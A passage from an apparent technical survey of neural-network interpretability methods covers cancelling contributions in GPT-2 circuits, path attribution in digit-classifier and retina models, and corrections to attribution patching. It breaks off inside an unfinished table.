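Ablating every head does less damage than ablating only the circuit. This held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain it.

To describe such results, they define the cross-interaction of two groups as the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

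$$\mathrm{xINT}(A, B) = \mathrm{NIE}(A \text{ and } B) - \mathrm{NIE}(A) - \mathrm{NIE}(B)$$

They report a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other heads. The sum 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 is 3.67, which matches the measured 3.68 up to rounding.

The cross-interaction shows how the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the circuit. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is already ablated, the fall is 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08, which means the logit difference rises by 1.08. These heads therefore push the model toward Mary when the circuit is working but toward John when it is not. If the intact logit difference was about 3.56, ablating the circuit alone leaves the model favouring John by about 1.2, and ablating every head leaves the logit difference close to zero.

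Gross attribution does not reveal this. Both groups have positive effects when measured alone, so N and G are both 6.19 and the cancellation ratio is 1. But their joint effect is about 40 percent smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Faithfulness tests have the same problem because they ablate everything outside a circuit, and so measure the heads outside it only while the circuit is present.

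With more than two components, the joint effect equals the sum of the individual NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. For 26 heads, there are about 67 million such subsets.

### Backups that do not back up the name movers

A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as expected of a backup, and a negative one means that each matters less. A redundant head usually has a negative INT but a positive cross-interaction with the head it duplicates. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repetition have negative cross-interactions, because the S-inhibition heads rely on the detectors' output.

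Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's cross-interaction with the three name movers as a group. Of the four backups that resemble name movers, only L10H6 has a larger effect when the name movers are absent, by 0.10. The other three, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have about the same effect with or without the name movers, with cross-interactions no larger than 0.02 in absolute value. All four had seemed the most likely replacements because they have negative INT.

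The larger gains come from heads that look less like name movers. L10H2, which copies both names equally, goes from +0.05 to +0.31. L11H2, which favours John, goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it normally hurts the model but helps it after the ablation. These two heads account for 0.86 of the eight backups' combined gain of 1.06. L10H7, a negative head, goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a larger change than all eight backups combined, which makes it the biggest single contributor to self-repair by this measure.

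Wang and colleagues' label may still be right for the three heads that don't gain. They selected backups by direct effect on the logits, whereas NIE also includes effects through later heads. A backup could write "Mary" more strongly after the ablation while a later head suppressed the increase.

INT therefore can't identify what a head is a backup for. It compares the head's effect when everything else is clean with its effect when everything else is corrupted, and the name movers are only part of what changes between the two.

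### Searching for backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the comparison with the name movers present and absent into a search method. They ablate each candidate head in the intact model, then ablate it again after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. They measure each effect as a weighted average of squared changes across all the logits, so the method doesn't require the right answer. The change in a head's effect includes its interactions with the name movers in pairs, triples and larger groups, and measuring it takes only two ablations per head.

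In their experiments, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model alone did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads instead, with similar damage, lowered the 94 percent figure to 40 percent, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

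Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with large variation between runs.

A high success rate at ranking the known backups is consistent with the finding that three of them barely gain. This is because a head with a tiny increase still outranks the many heads whose effects shrink, and because Gong and colleagues measured changes in all the logits instead of just two.

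Ranking by size can also misrank heads that change sign. Applied to the logit difference alone, it would give L11H2 a negative score, because the head's average effect goes from −0.36 to 0.24 and so shrinks in absolute value, even though L11H2 gains more than any other backup head.

Conditional co-ablation requires the experimenter to know which heads to remove first. It also works less well outside the known backups. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

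Another approach is to stop the other heads from compensating. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) hold some of the later heads, which they call witnesses, at their values from the original run. With ordinary noising, the backup group had an NIE of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With the witnesses held fixed, the name movers had the larger NIE, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backup group.

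Experimenters rarely know which heads to hold fixed, so the method averages over randomly chosen witnesses. Because trying every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, JuntaLearner, the search algorithm in the same paper, searches for sets of heads with large joint effects, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. Patching heads in sets already reveals some redundancy, because a head and its backup may be in the same set. The benefit of adding witnesses therefore varies between models, and of the three models in the study, it was largest in Qwen3-1.7B.

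## An active neuron with almost no net contribution

A neuron can be strongly active and still have almost no net effect on a network's output, either because later neurons barely respond to it or because their responses cancel. Ablating the neuron doesn't distinguish the two cases, because ablation removes all its routes to the output at once. Liu and colleagues tell the cases apart by dividing a neuron's contribution among its routes. Their main example comes from a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

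Active units with little net effect seem to be common. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) examines the image classifier ResNet-50, which is made up of channels that each respond to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. At every layer studied, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. These cancel when added together, which explains part of the difference. Cancellation across positions can't be the whole explanation, because a neuron at a single position still has many routes to the output, and its effects along those routes can also cancel.

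### The contribution of a path

A path runs from one input feature to the output through one neuron in each layer. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum over paths, and each path's term is the product of the slopes along its connections. Integrated gradients averages this slope, so one can divide it path by path. If A₀ is the input feature, A₁, A₂ and so on are the activations along the path, and A_L is the output, the path's contribution is

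$$C_{\text{path}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{dA_0}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The last factor is the input feature's change from its baseline value. All the path contributions sum to the change in the output because integrated gradients satisfies completeness.

A neuron's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the paths through it. In a network without shortcuts, every path passes through exactly one neuron in each layer, so the contributions of a layer's neurons add up to the change in the output. Every path through a neuron leaves it by exactly one connection, so the contributions of its outgoing connections add up to the neuron's own. Liu and colleagues call this property hierarchical completeness. Gross totals can be compared between levels because the net sum is the same at every level.

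The formula itself is older, and Lu, Mardziel and colleagues used it in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) to study how a pre-transformer language model chooses between "run" and "runs" after "The boys behind the tree". The strongest path from the subject favoured the correct verb. When the second noun differed in number from the subject, the equivalent path from that noun tended to favour the wrong verb. Replacing the activations on the second noun's path with averages raised accuracy from 74 to 94 percent for singular subjects followed by plural nouns, and from 80 to 92 percent for the reverse. When both nouns were plural, accuracy fell from 97 to 91 percent. This is good evidence that paths can oppose each other, but the study did not compare how much they cancel at different levels.

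### A direct and an indirect path that cancel

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two inputs, a and b, and one hidden neuron, c = ab. The output is

$$d = a + b - c = a + b - ab$$

If each input is either 0 or 2, the output is 2 when exactly one input is 2 and 0 otherwise.

Input a affects the output directly and through c. With a baseline of zero, the inputs partway along the line are αa and αb. The direct path has a slope of 1 throughout, so it contributes a. On the indirect path, the slope of c with respect to a is αb and the slope of d with respect to c is −1, which gives

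$$\int_0^1 (-1)(\alpha b)\,a\,d\alpha = -\frac{ab}{2}$$

When b = 2, this is −a, and the two paths cancel exactly. For a = 1 and b = 2, the four paths have these contributions, shown beside the effects of switching single paths on:

| Path | Contribution | Effect with all other paths on | Effect with all other paths off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a → d | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
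| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → d | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Only the contributions sum to the output, which is 1. In this network, each contribution equals the path's Shapley value and the average of the path's values in the other two columns.

The attribution of zero to a is therefore also an average. Raising a from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1 when b is 2, but raises it from 0 to 1 when b is 0. The example has both opposing paths and the dependence on context that made the name mover head L9H9 hard to score in GPT-2.

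### A silent neuron in a digit classifier

The digit classifier takes 784 pixels, passes them through three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons and produces ten logits, one per digit. It is more than 95 percent accurate. Liu and colleagues looked in the first hidden layer for a neuron that was active on at least 30 percent of the validation images, ranked in the top quarter by average absolute contribution to the correct logit, and had a contribution that correlated little with its activation. Because they chose neuron 13 using these criteria, it is not a typical neuron.

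Neuron 13 mostly has the same pattern of effects on the ten logits, scaled by how active it is. It lowers the logit for 3 on images of other digits, but contributes almost nothing to that logit on images of 3, even though it is often active on them (561 of 1,012 validation images). This is useful in a classifier, since lowering the logit for 3 helps only when the digit isn't a 3.

A signal from neuron 13 can pass through any of 128 neurons in the second hidden layer and then any of 128 in the third, so it has 16,384 paths to the logit for 3. Adding up the paths through each second-layer neuron gives 128 sums. On images of 3, the positive and negative totals nearly cancel for both the individual paths and the 128 sums, but both totals are larger in magnitude for the individual paths. Liu and colleagues plot these totals but don't give their values.

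In other cases, neuron 13 has a large net effect, raising the logit for 9 or lowering the logit for 8. Nearly all of the second-layer parts then have the same sign, but the paths within them still include large positive and negative totals. These totals are similar in size to those for the 3. The neuron therefore has almost no net effect for the 3 because its paths cancel more closely, not because they are weaker.

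Some second-layer neurons have a near-zero total contribution because strong positive and negative paths through them cancel, and others because all the paths through them are weak.

Even the path-level figures are net values, because each of the 16,384 contributions is already a sum over all the input pixels, and Liu and colleagues average over images before separating positive from negative contributions.

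Liu and colleagues also argue that paths give a sparser description than neurons, because the fraction of paths needed to reproduce neuron 13's pattern of contributions is about 100 times smaller than the fraction of neurons needed. But there are 64 times as many of these paths as neurons in the two later layers, so the numbers of paths and neurons needed are similar. For the whole network, they report that less than 0.1 percent of paths account for half the output change, compared with about 10 percent of the neurons in a layer. But the network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1 percent is 1.6 million paths, while 10 percent of a layer is 13 neurons.

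### Checks on the cancellation

The main analysis uses a black image as the baseline. Liu and colleagues repeated it with a grey image, a white image and the average of all validation images. The positive and negative totals changed little, while the net contribution varied somewhat, as expected for a small difference between large totals. The strongest paths under each new baseline generally overlapped by more than 80 percent with those under the black one.

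On a few images, changing the baseline reversed the sign of almost every path. This happened when neuron 13's activation on the image was between its activations on the two baselines, so the paths accounted for an increase from one baseline and a decrease from the other.

Numerical error is an unlikely cause of the cancellation. With the 64 integration steps used here, the error in a path's contribution was at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

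A more important check is whether the opposing parts have real effects when removed separately. Liu and colleagues replaced the signal along all of neuron 13's positive paths with its value from the black image, then did the same for all its negative paths and for all its paths together. They did this for every combination of ten input digits and ten logits. The resulting changes closely matched the positive, negative and net totals, which is strong evidence that the totals describe real effects in the network. In GPT-2, by contrast, self-repair can make the effect of removing a head much smaller than its contribution.

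The match could still depend on the state of the rest of the network, so Liu and colleagues repeated the replacement for the 100 strongest paths in about 3,000 contexts. In each context, they held a random set of the other first-layer neurons at their black-image values. Each path's effect varied between contexts, but its contribution stayed close to the typical effect.

### How common the pattern is

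To see whether neuron 13 was unusual, Liu and colleagues measured gross and net contributions for all 128 first-layer neurons and all 100 combinations of input digit and logit. Of the 12,800 cases, 12,400 had a gross contribution above zero. Measuring full paths instead of the connections between the first two hidden layers made the cancellation ratio roughly three times as large. The refinement inequality guarantees that the ratio can't fall, but it doesn't determine how much it rises.

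Neurons with the same net contribution varied widely in gross contribution, so some small net contributions came from weak paths and others from strong paths that mostly cancelled out.

Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had nearly identical distributions of the ratio. The result is therefore not an accident of one training run, but all three networks had the same design and learned the same task, so it is little evidence about other networks. It also doesn't show whether training creates the cancellation, since any network with many positive and negative weights would have some.

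### Finding the strongest paths

Listing 16,384 paths is easy, but the number grows exponentially with depth. A network with twelve hidden layers of 128 neurons and the same 784 inputs has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths to each logit. Liu and colleagues use a search that finds the k paths with the largest absolute contributions without listing the rest.

The search first works backward from the output to calculate, for each neuron, the largest absolute product of slopes along any route from there to the output. It uses these values to put an upper limit on all paths that share a given beginning. Suppose a neuron connects to neuron p with a slope of 2 and to neuron q with a slope of −3. If the largest absolute product is 4 from p onward and 1 from q onward, no path through p can exceed 8 in absolute value and none through q can exceed 3. The search extends p first. If it finds complete paths with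 products of 8 and −4 there, these must be the two strongest, and it doesn't need to search the paths through q.

A search that followed the strongest connection would have started with q. In the digit classifier, a search that kept the strongest connections at each layer had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested before it found all the top paths, and one that kept the strongest neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many.

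With several integration steps, the limit for a partial path is

$$|C_{\text{path}}| \le \sum_t |v_t|\,R(t)$$

Here vₜ is the part of the product already fixed at step t, including the input change and the step's weight. R(t) is the largest absolute product from there to the output. The limit is loose when the terms for different steps have opposite signs, or when different routes are strongest at different steps. The search always returns the right paths, but it isn't guaranteed to be fast. It found the 100,000 strongest paths in the twelve-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop, but needed up to 80 gigabytes of memory.

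The search also doesn't provide the gross contribution G, which is a total over all paths. In a deep network, the strongest paths give only a lower bound on G, and a bound from 100,000 of 10²⁸ paths could be far below G.

### Excitation and inhibition in a model of the retina

Neuroscientists call positive effects excitatory and negative effects inhibitory, and have long known that the retina computes by cancelling one with the other. For example, some retinal cells respond to a moving object but not when an eye movement shifts the whole image. All motion excites these cells, but inhibition cancels the excitation when the surroundings move in the same way. This important computation leaves the net response to an eye movement close to zero.

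Liu and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts the firing of 36 mouse ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. The network has two hidden layers of 16 channels each. Each pair of channels across the two layers counts as one path, so each cell has 256 paths, each already summed over positions in the image. The median ratio of gross to net contribution was 6.2, with a range from 2.7 to 12.8, and inhibition made up 45 percent of the gross.

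In the cell that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths passed through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory paths. The inhibitory paths became active just as excitation peaked, which suggests that inhibition sharpens the cell's response rather than constantly suppressing it. Per-channel contributions wouldn't show which paths oppose each other, because each one sums the excitatory and inhibitory paths through a channel.

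The baseline matters more here than in the digit classifier. The median ratio was 6.2 with the movie's average frame as the baseline, 6.4 with a black screen and 8.2 with a grey one. Retraining the model from different random weights barely changed the ratio for the main example cell, from 3.0 to 3.1.

These results come from a model whose predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the cells' average recorded responses. Correcting for noise in the recordings raises the median to 0.60. The paths are best treated as hypotheses about the retina that experiments could test.

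### Larger networks

The largest network in the study is a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention heads and MLPs. Liu and colleagues chose two of its layers and grouped the paths by whether they passed through one of the twelve heads in each layer or bypassed the heads through the residual stream. They did not follow single neurons through the network.

For images of pill bottles, paths through a head in both layer 3 and layer 9 contributed little compared with paths through a head in only one of those layers. Those through both still included opposing positive and negative parts, and some patterns of opposition changed sign from image to image. Contributions were divided quite differently among the paths in other pairs of layers, and between layers 1 and 10 most of the output bypassed the heads. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021) had also found that much of the information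 in a language model bypasses the attention heads, in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*.

An exact search over single neurons is still impractical in language models. Storing the slopes between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Calculating them as needed would save memory but take longer, and Liu and colleagues have not tested the search at that scale.

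Researchers can search over whole heads and MLPs instead, but the shortcuts they use may discard cancelling paths. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) build paths backward from the output and drop any partial path whose effect falls below a threshold. They assume no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This fails when a partial path has two strong extensions that cancel, and the search would then miss both. Their method did well on GPT-2 small but poorly on the larger Qwen2.5, where they suspect it explored too few paths. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) follows only the paths with the most attention and then keeps those that rank the answer among the top 100 tokens, so it probably omits paths that suppress the answer.

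Exact sums are feasible in language models when the groups of paths are large. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave two models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked about one of the names. Shu slightly changed the middle-layer activations along a direction that encodes how the two colours relate, then measured how quickly the preference for the right answer changed. Repeating this with selected late attention layers, late MLPs or both held at their original outputs divided the effect into four groups of paths. The values are in thousandths:

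| Late layers on the path | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither kind | −0.7 | +4.2 |
| Attention only | −12.7 | +4.2 |
| MLPs only | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Both kinds | +6.0 | −0.6 |
| Net | −7.4 | +5.2 |
| Gross | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Cancellation ratio | 2.6 | 2.2 |

In Llama, paths through both attention and MLP layers offset almost half of the effect of paths through attention alone. Qwen's −0.6 is not clearly different from zero, but its MLP paths oppose the first two groups. These figures measure the response to a small change in activations, not contributions from a baseline. Each group contains a very large number of paths, so the ratios of 2.6 and 2.2 are lower bounds on the cancellation between individual paths.

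## Opposite signs in attribution patching scores

Exact patching is slow because each component needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from gradients, and researchers often use it to decide which heads, neurons or connections to examine. Positive and negative contributions to its scores can cancel in two places. A component's direct and indirect effects can cancel within a single score, which magnifies any error in the estimate. Scores from different token positions or prompts can also cancel when a researcher adds them into one number per component.

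### The estimate and its cost

Let x be a clean prompt and x′ a corrupted one, n(x) a component's activation on x, and M the output measure, such as the logit difference. Activation patching replaces n(x) with n(x′) and records the change in M. Attribution patching estimates that change as

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x)}$$

The first factor is how far the patch moves the activation, and the second is the slope of M on the clean prompt. The estimate is exact if the slope stays the same over the whole patch.

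Running the model once on each of the two prompts gives all the activations. One backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients in training, gives all the slopes. These three passes are enough to score every component, however many there are.

The method also works for edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) scored every edge this way and kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. On two of three tasks, this did better than a much slower search using exact patches at recovering the circuits earlier researchers had found by hand. The scores were not very accurate, though. On the third task, completing Python documentation, they explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects.

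Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank components by the absolute value of the estimate, then run exact activation patching on them from the top of the list down. An estimate that is too high wastes one patch, but one that is far too low is worse because the experimenter may never reach that component and discover the error.

They found two common causes of such misses, saturation and cancellation. In saturation, an attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes, so its slope is nearly zero even when the full patch would change it a lot. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use slopes only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

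### Direct and indirect effects

In the earlier example, a neuron's effects of +10 and −9 gave an estimated total of 0.1 instead of 1, because the method overstated the negative effect by a tenth. Suppose that +10 is the direct effect and −9 the indirect one. The direct effect passes through almost nothing nonlinear, so its slope gives a good estimate. The indirect effect passes through later heads and MLPs, where slopes change along the way, so its estimate is more likely to be wrong. If the method instead understated the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total would be 1.9, which an exact patch would correct.

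To catch neurons like this one, Kramár and colleagues proposed GradDrop. It works as follows in a model with L layers:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero. This removes every path through that layer from the estimates, as if its output stayed at its clean value.
2. Recalculate the estimate for every component.
3. Repeat for each of the other layers.
4. Add up the absolute values of a component's L estimates and divide by L − 1.

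$$\hat c_{\mathrm{GD}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

Here Î_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ dropped. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. The table applies the formula to the example neuron, placed in the first layer of a five-layer model, with an estimated direct effect of +10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9:

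| Layer dropped | Indirect effect all through layer 4 | Indirect effect split equally over layers 3, 4 and 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the neuron's own) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Sum divided by 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The neuron's score rises from 0.1 to 2.6, so it moves up the list and is more likely to be tested with an exact patch. Only that test can show whether the original 0.1 was wrong.

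GradDrop helps less in deeper models, because most layers aren't involved in the cancellation. In a 36-layer model with the whole indirect effect in one layer, the score is only 0.38. GradDrop also needs L backward passes instead of one, although reusing intermediate results lowers this to (L + 1)/2.

As evidence that cancellation had caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues compared direct and total effects in one test, which used Pythia-12B and prompts asking which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. For the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered, they divided the absolute value of the direct effect by that of the total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

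A ratio of 5.35 means the indirect effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect and is at least 4.35 times the total. The cancellation ratio for the two parts is then at least 9.7, and for the neuron with a ratio of 12.2 it is at least 23.4. These two neurons fit the explanation well, but the third doesn't because it has no direct effect for its indirect effect to cancel. Two indirect routes through different layers may have cancelled each other instead. GradDrop would also disrupt that kind of cancellation, but this ratio can't detect it.

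GradDrop helps mostly with single pairs of prompts. Contributions that nearly cancel on one pair usually cancel less completely on another, so averaging over many pairs already recovers most of the affected components. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP*, which combines GradDrop with the saturation fix, only for single pairs. For neurons scored over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching. They also leave GradDrop out of their method for edges, where opposing routes already have separate scores.

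Any version of attribution patching may miss some large effects, so Kramár and colleagues patch random sets of the low-ranked components and compare the average result with and without each component in the set. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still missing. The patches are exact, so errors in the slopes don't affect the result, but interactions like those among GPT-2's name movers can bias it.

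### Correcting the estimates

Two papers from 2026 try to repair the estimates themselves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for how the slope changes during the patch. If a is the component's original activation and δ the change that the patch makes, then

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

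The first term is the attribution patching estimate, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Calculating the second term takes one more backward pass for each component. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split δ into several equal steps and apply the correction at each one. With K steps, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of K².

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" in the table is the indirect object task from the previous GPT-2 experiments, and "facts" is factual recall:

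| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well on the names task in two of the three models, and poorly on facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the patch is too large for two terms to approximate well. Five steps reduce the error to below its uncorrected value.

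Integrated gradients, computed from the original activation to the patched one, do about as well as the five-step correction on the smaller models. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for the 8-billion-parameter model, at about 25 GPU-days per task. But by their count, five steps of their method use as many backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients, so the practical advantage of their method is hard to judge.

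Most components don't need correcting. To find the ones that do, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate, ignoring signs:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

This score is well suited to detecting cancellation. If the example neuron has an estimate of 0.1 and the second-order term is the missing 0.9, its score is 9, far above the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 that they use. When the estimate is exactly zero, they treat the score as infinite. But a component with a tiny estimate can have a high score even when the error is trivial. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large.

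In a test on GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation. However, the score contains the second-order term, so calculating it exactly for every component already involves the computation needed for a one-step correction. The saving is clearer when the flagged components then receive the multi-step correction, which takes more computation.

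One of Zhang and Wang's examples is L4H11, a GPT-2 head that helps detect the repeated name. It ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head had a score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang did not check whether opposing paths caused this error, and their results don't show how much of the overall improvement comes from cancellation.

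Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons exactly and add the median error to the estimates of all the unmeasured neurons. They use the rest of their patching budget to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

With 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time for exact patches alone. The reductions were 11 to 24 percent in a 14-billion-parameter model and 14 to 18 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. But in Gemma both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain is mainly in the many smaller estimates. A shared shift is also unlikely to correct the estimate for a neuron whose own error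 is unusually large, and the search for large estimates will miss a neuron whose estimate has cancelled to nearly zero.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured attention heads exactly on some prompts and used each head's average error to correct its average score on other prompts. On factual recall, the correction reduced the error in the average scores by 75 to 79 percent in two models. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 percent. They had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimated score was large, and they think its errors on those prompts were not typical of its errors overall.

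They also explain that correcting an average requires the sign of the errors as well as their typical size, while choosing what to patch requires only the size. Suppose a head's estimate is too low by 3 on half of the prompts and too high by 3 on the other half. The errors cancel, so the average needs no correction, but the estimate for any single prompt is badly wrong and worth replacing with an exact patch.

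### Sums over token positions

Even perfect estimates can cancel when a researcher adds them up. An edge operates at every token position in a prompt, and a common practice is to add its signed scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, illustrate the problem with three edges and two positions:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
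| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| Second | +1 | +3 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | −10 | +12 | 2 | 22 |

The signed sum ranks the first edge last, although it has by far the largest effect at either position. Taking absolute values before summing reverses the ranking.

To see how often this matters, they ranked GPT-2 small's edges on the names task in two ways. One ranking added signed scores over positions and then took the absolute value for each prompt, while the other took absolute values at every position. Of the edges in the top 1 percent, 17.1 percent differed between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9 percent in a control that applied the same method to different subsets of the prompts. For the top 10 percent of edges, the figures were 12.1 and 2.3 percent. Both rankings took absolute values before combining prompts, so the difference must come from cancellation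 between positions.

This shows that the choice affects the ranking, but not which ranking is better. If an experimenter plans to patch an edge at all positions together, the signed sum is the right first-order estimate, and removing the first edge in the table would change little. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses the signed sum this way to study reasoning in which a language model commits to deceiving someone. It ranks attention heads by signed scores summed over every token of the sentence where the commitment occurs, then patches that whole sentence, so the sum matches the intervention. The sum would be misleading only if someone took a low total to mean that the head did nothing at any particular word.

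However, adding absolute values favours edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions gets a total of 3 and outranks one that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other. Haklay and colleagues compared the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value at any position. The top 1 percent of edges differed by 17.5 percent between the two methods, compared with 3.6 percent in the control. Replacing the net total with the sum of absolute values can therefore change the ranking about as much as the cancellation did.

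They avoid the sum by scoring each edge separately at each position. They also score the connections through which attention moves information between positions. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 41. Circuits that could include an edge at some positions and leave it out at others were as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude more edges. Part of this gain may come from recovering cancelled edges, and part from leaving out edges at positions where they do nothing. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

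Separate positions are harder to use when prompts differ in length, since the fifth word of one prompt may have nothing to do with the fifth word of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the first year. They return to adding signed scores, first over the tokens in each span and then over prompts. Opposite effects inside a span can still cancel, so the choice of spans matters. In the example about years, their own division split the first year into two pairs of digits, while a language model's division put all four digits into one span. The small circuits found with the language model's division were less faithful, though the larger ones did better.

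Dividing a component too finely can also hide its effect. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the attention output of layer 18 appeared to do nothing when patched one position at a time, but had a prominent effect when all 34 positions were patched together. The layer probably makes a small contribution at several positions, each too weak to notice. This can happen without opposite signs, and taking absolute values would not help if a threshold had already removed each small effect.

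### Absolute values before or after averaging

The same choice arises when combining prompts. For a component with effects I₁, …, I_D on D pairs of prompts, the two possible scores are

$$\text{absolute value after averaging} = \Big|\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} I_d\Big|, \qquad \text{absolute value before averaging} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}|I_d|$$

The second can never be smaller than the first. Three invented neurons show what each score rewards:

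| Neuron | Estimated effect on each prompt | After averaging | Before averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | +0.4 on every prompt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Opposing | +3 on half, −3 on half | 0 | 3 |
| Noise only | +0.5 on half, −0.5 on half, all of it error | 0 | 0.5 |

Taking absolute values before averaging recovers the opposing neuron, but it also ranks pure noise above a small, reliable effect. Adding more prompts doesn't solve this, because the absolute values of random errors don't cancel the way signed errors do.

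Syed et al. and Kramár et al. both take the absolute value of each score before averaging. Kramár et al. define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so their estimate can be too high even when every individual score is exact. Taking absolute values first still makes sense for a filter, because exact patches will later remove the false alarms.

They also checked whether effects really change sign between prompts. In an appendix, they patched Pythia models of several sizes on 120 prompt pairs for the names task and calculated 1 − |N|/G for the components. They report frequent cancellation across prompts. Because these were measured effects, errors in attribution patching can't have caused the cancellation. But they did not test how many important components a researcher would miss by averaging first, and say that a proper study of this was beyond their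 scope.

### Choosing edges by sign and size

The sign of a score helps show what role a component plays. When Syed and colleagues grouped GPT-2's edges by the head they start from, removing an edge from a name mover lowered the logit difference by 0.09 on average, while removing one from a negative name mover raised it by 0.31. Their method then ranks edges by absolute value, so the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

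This can produce a poor circuit. Imagine a model in which five edges each add 4 to the logit difference and two each subtract 5, for a total of 10. A researcher wants a circuit of five edges:

| How the researcher chooses | Edges kept | Circuit's logit difference | Share of the model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
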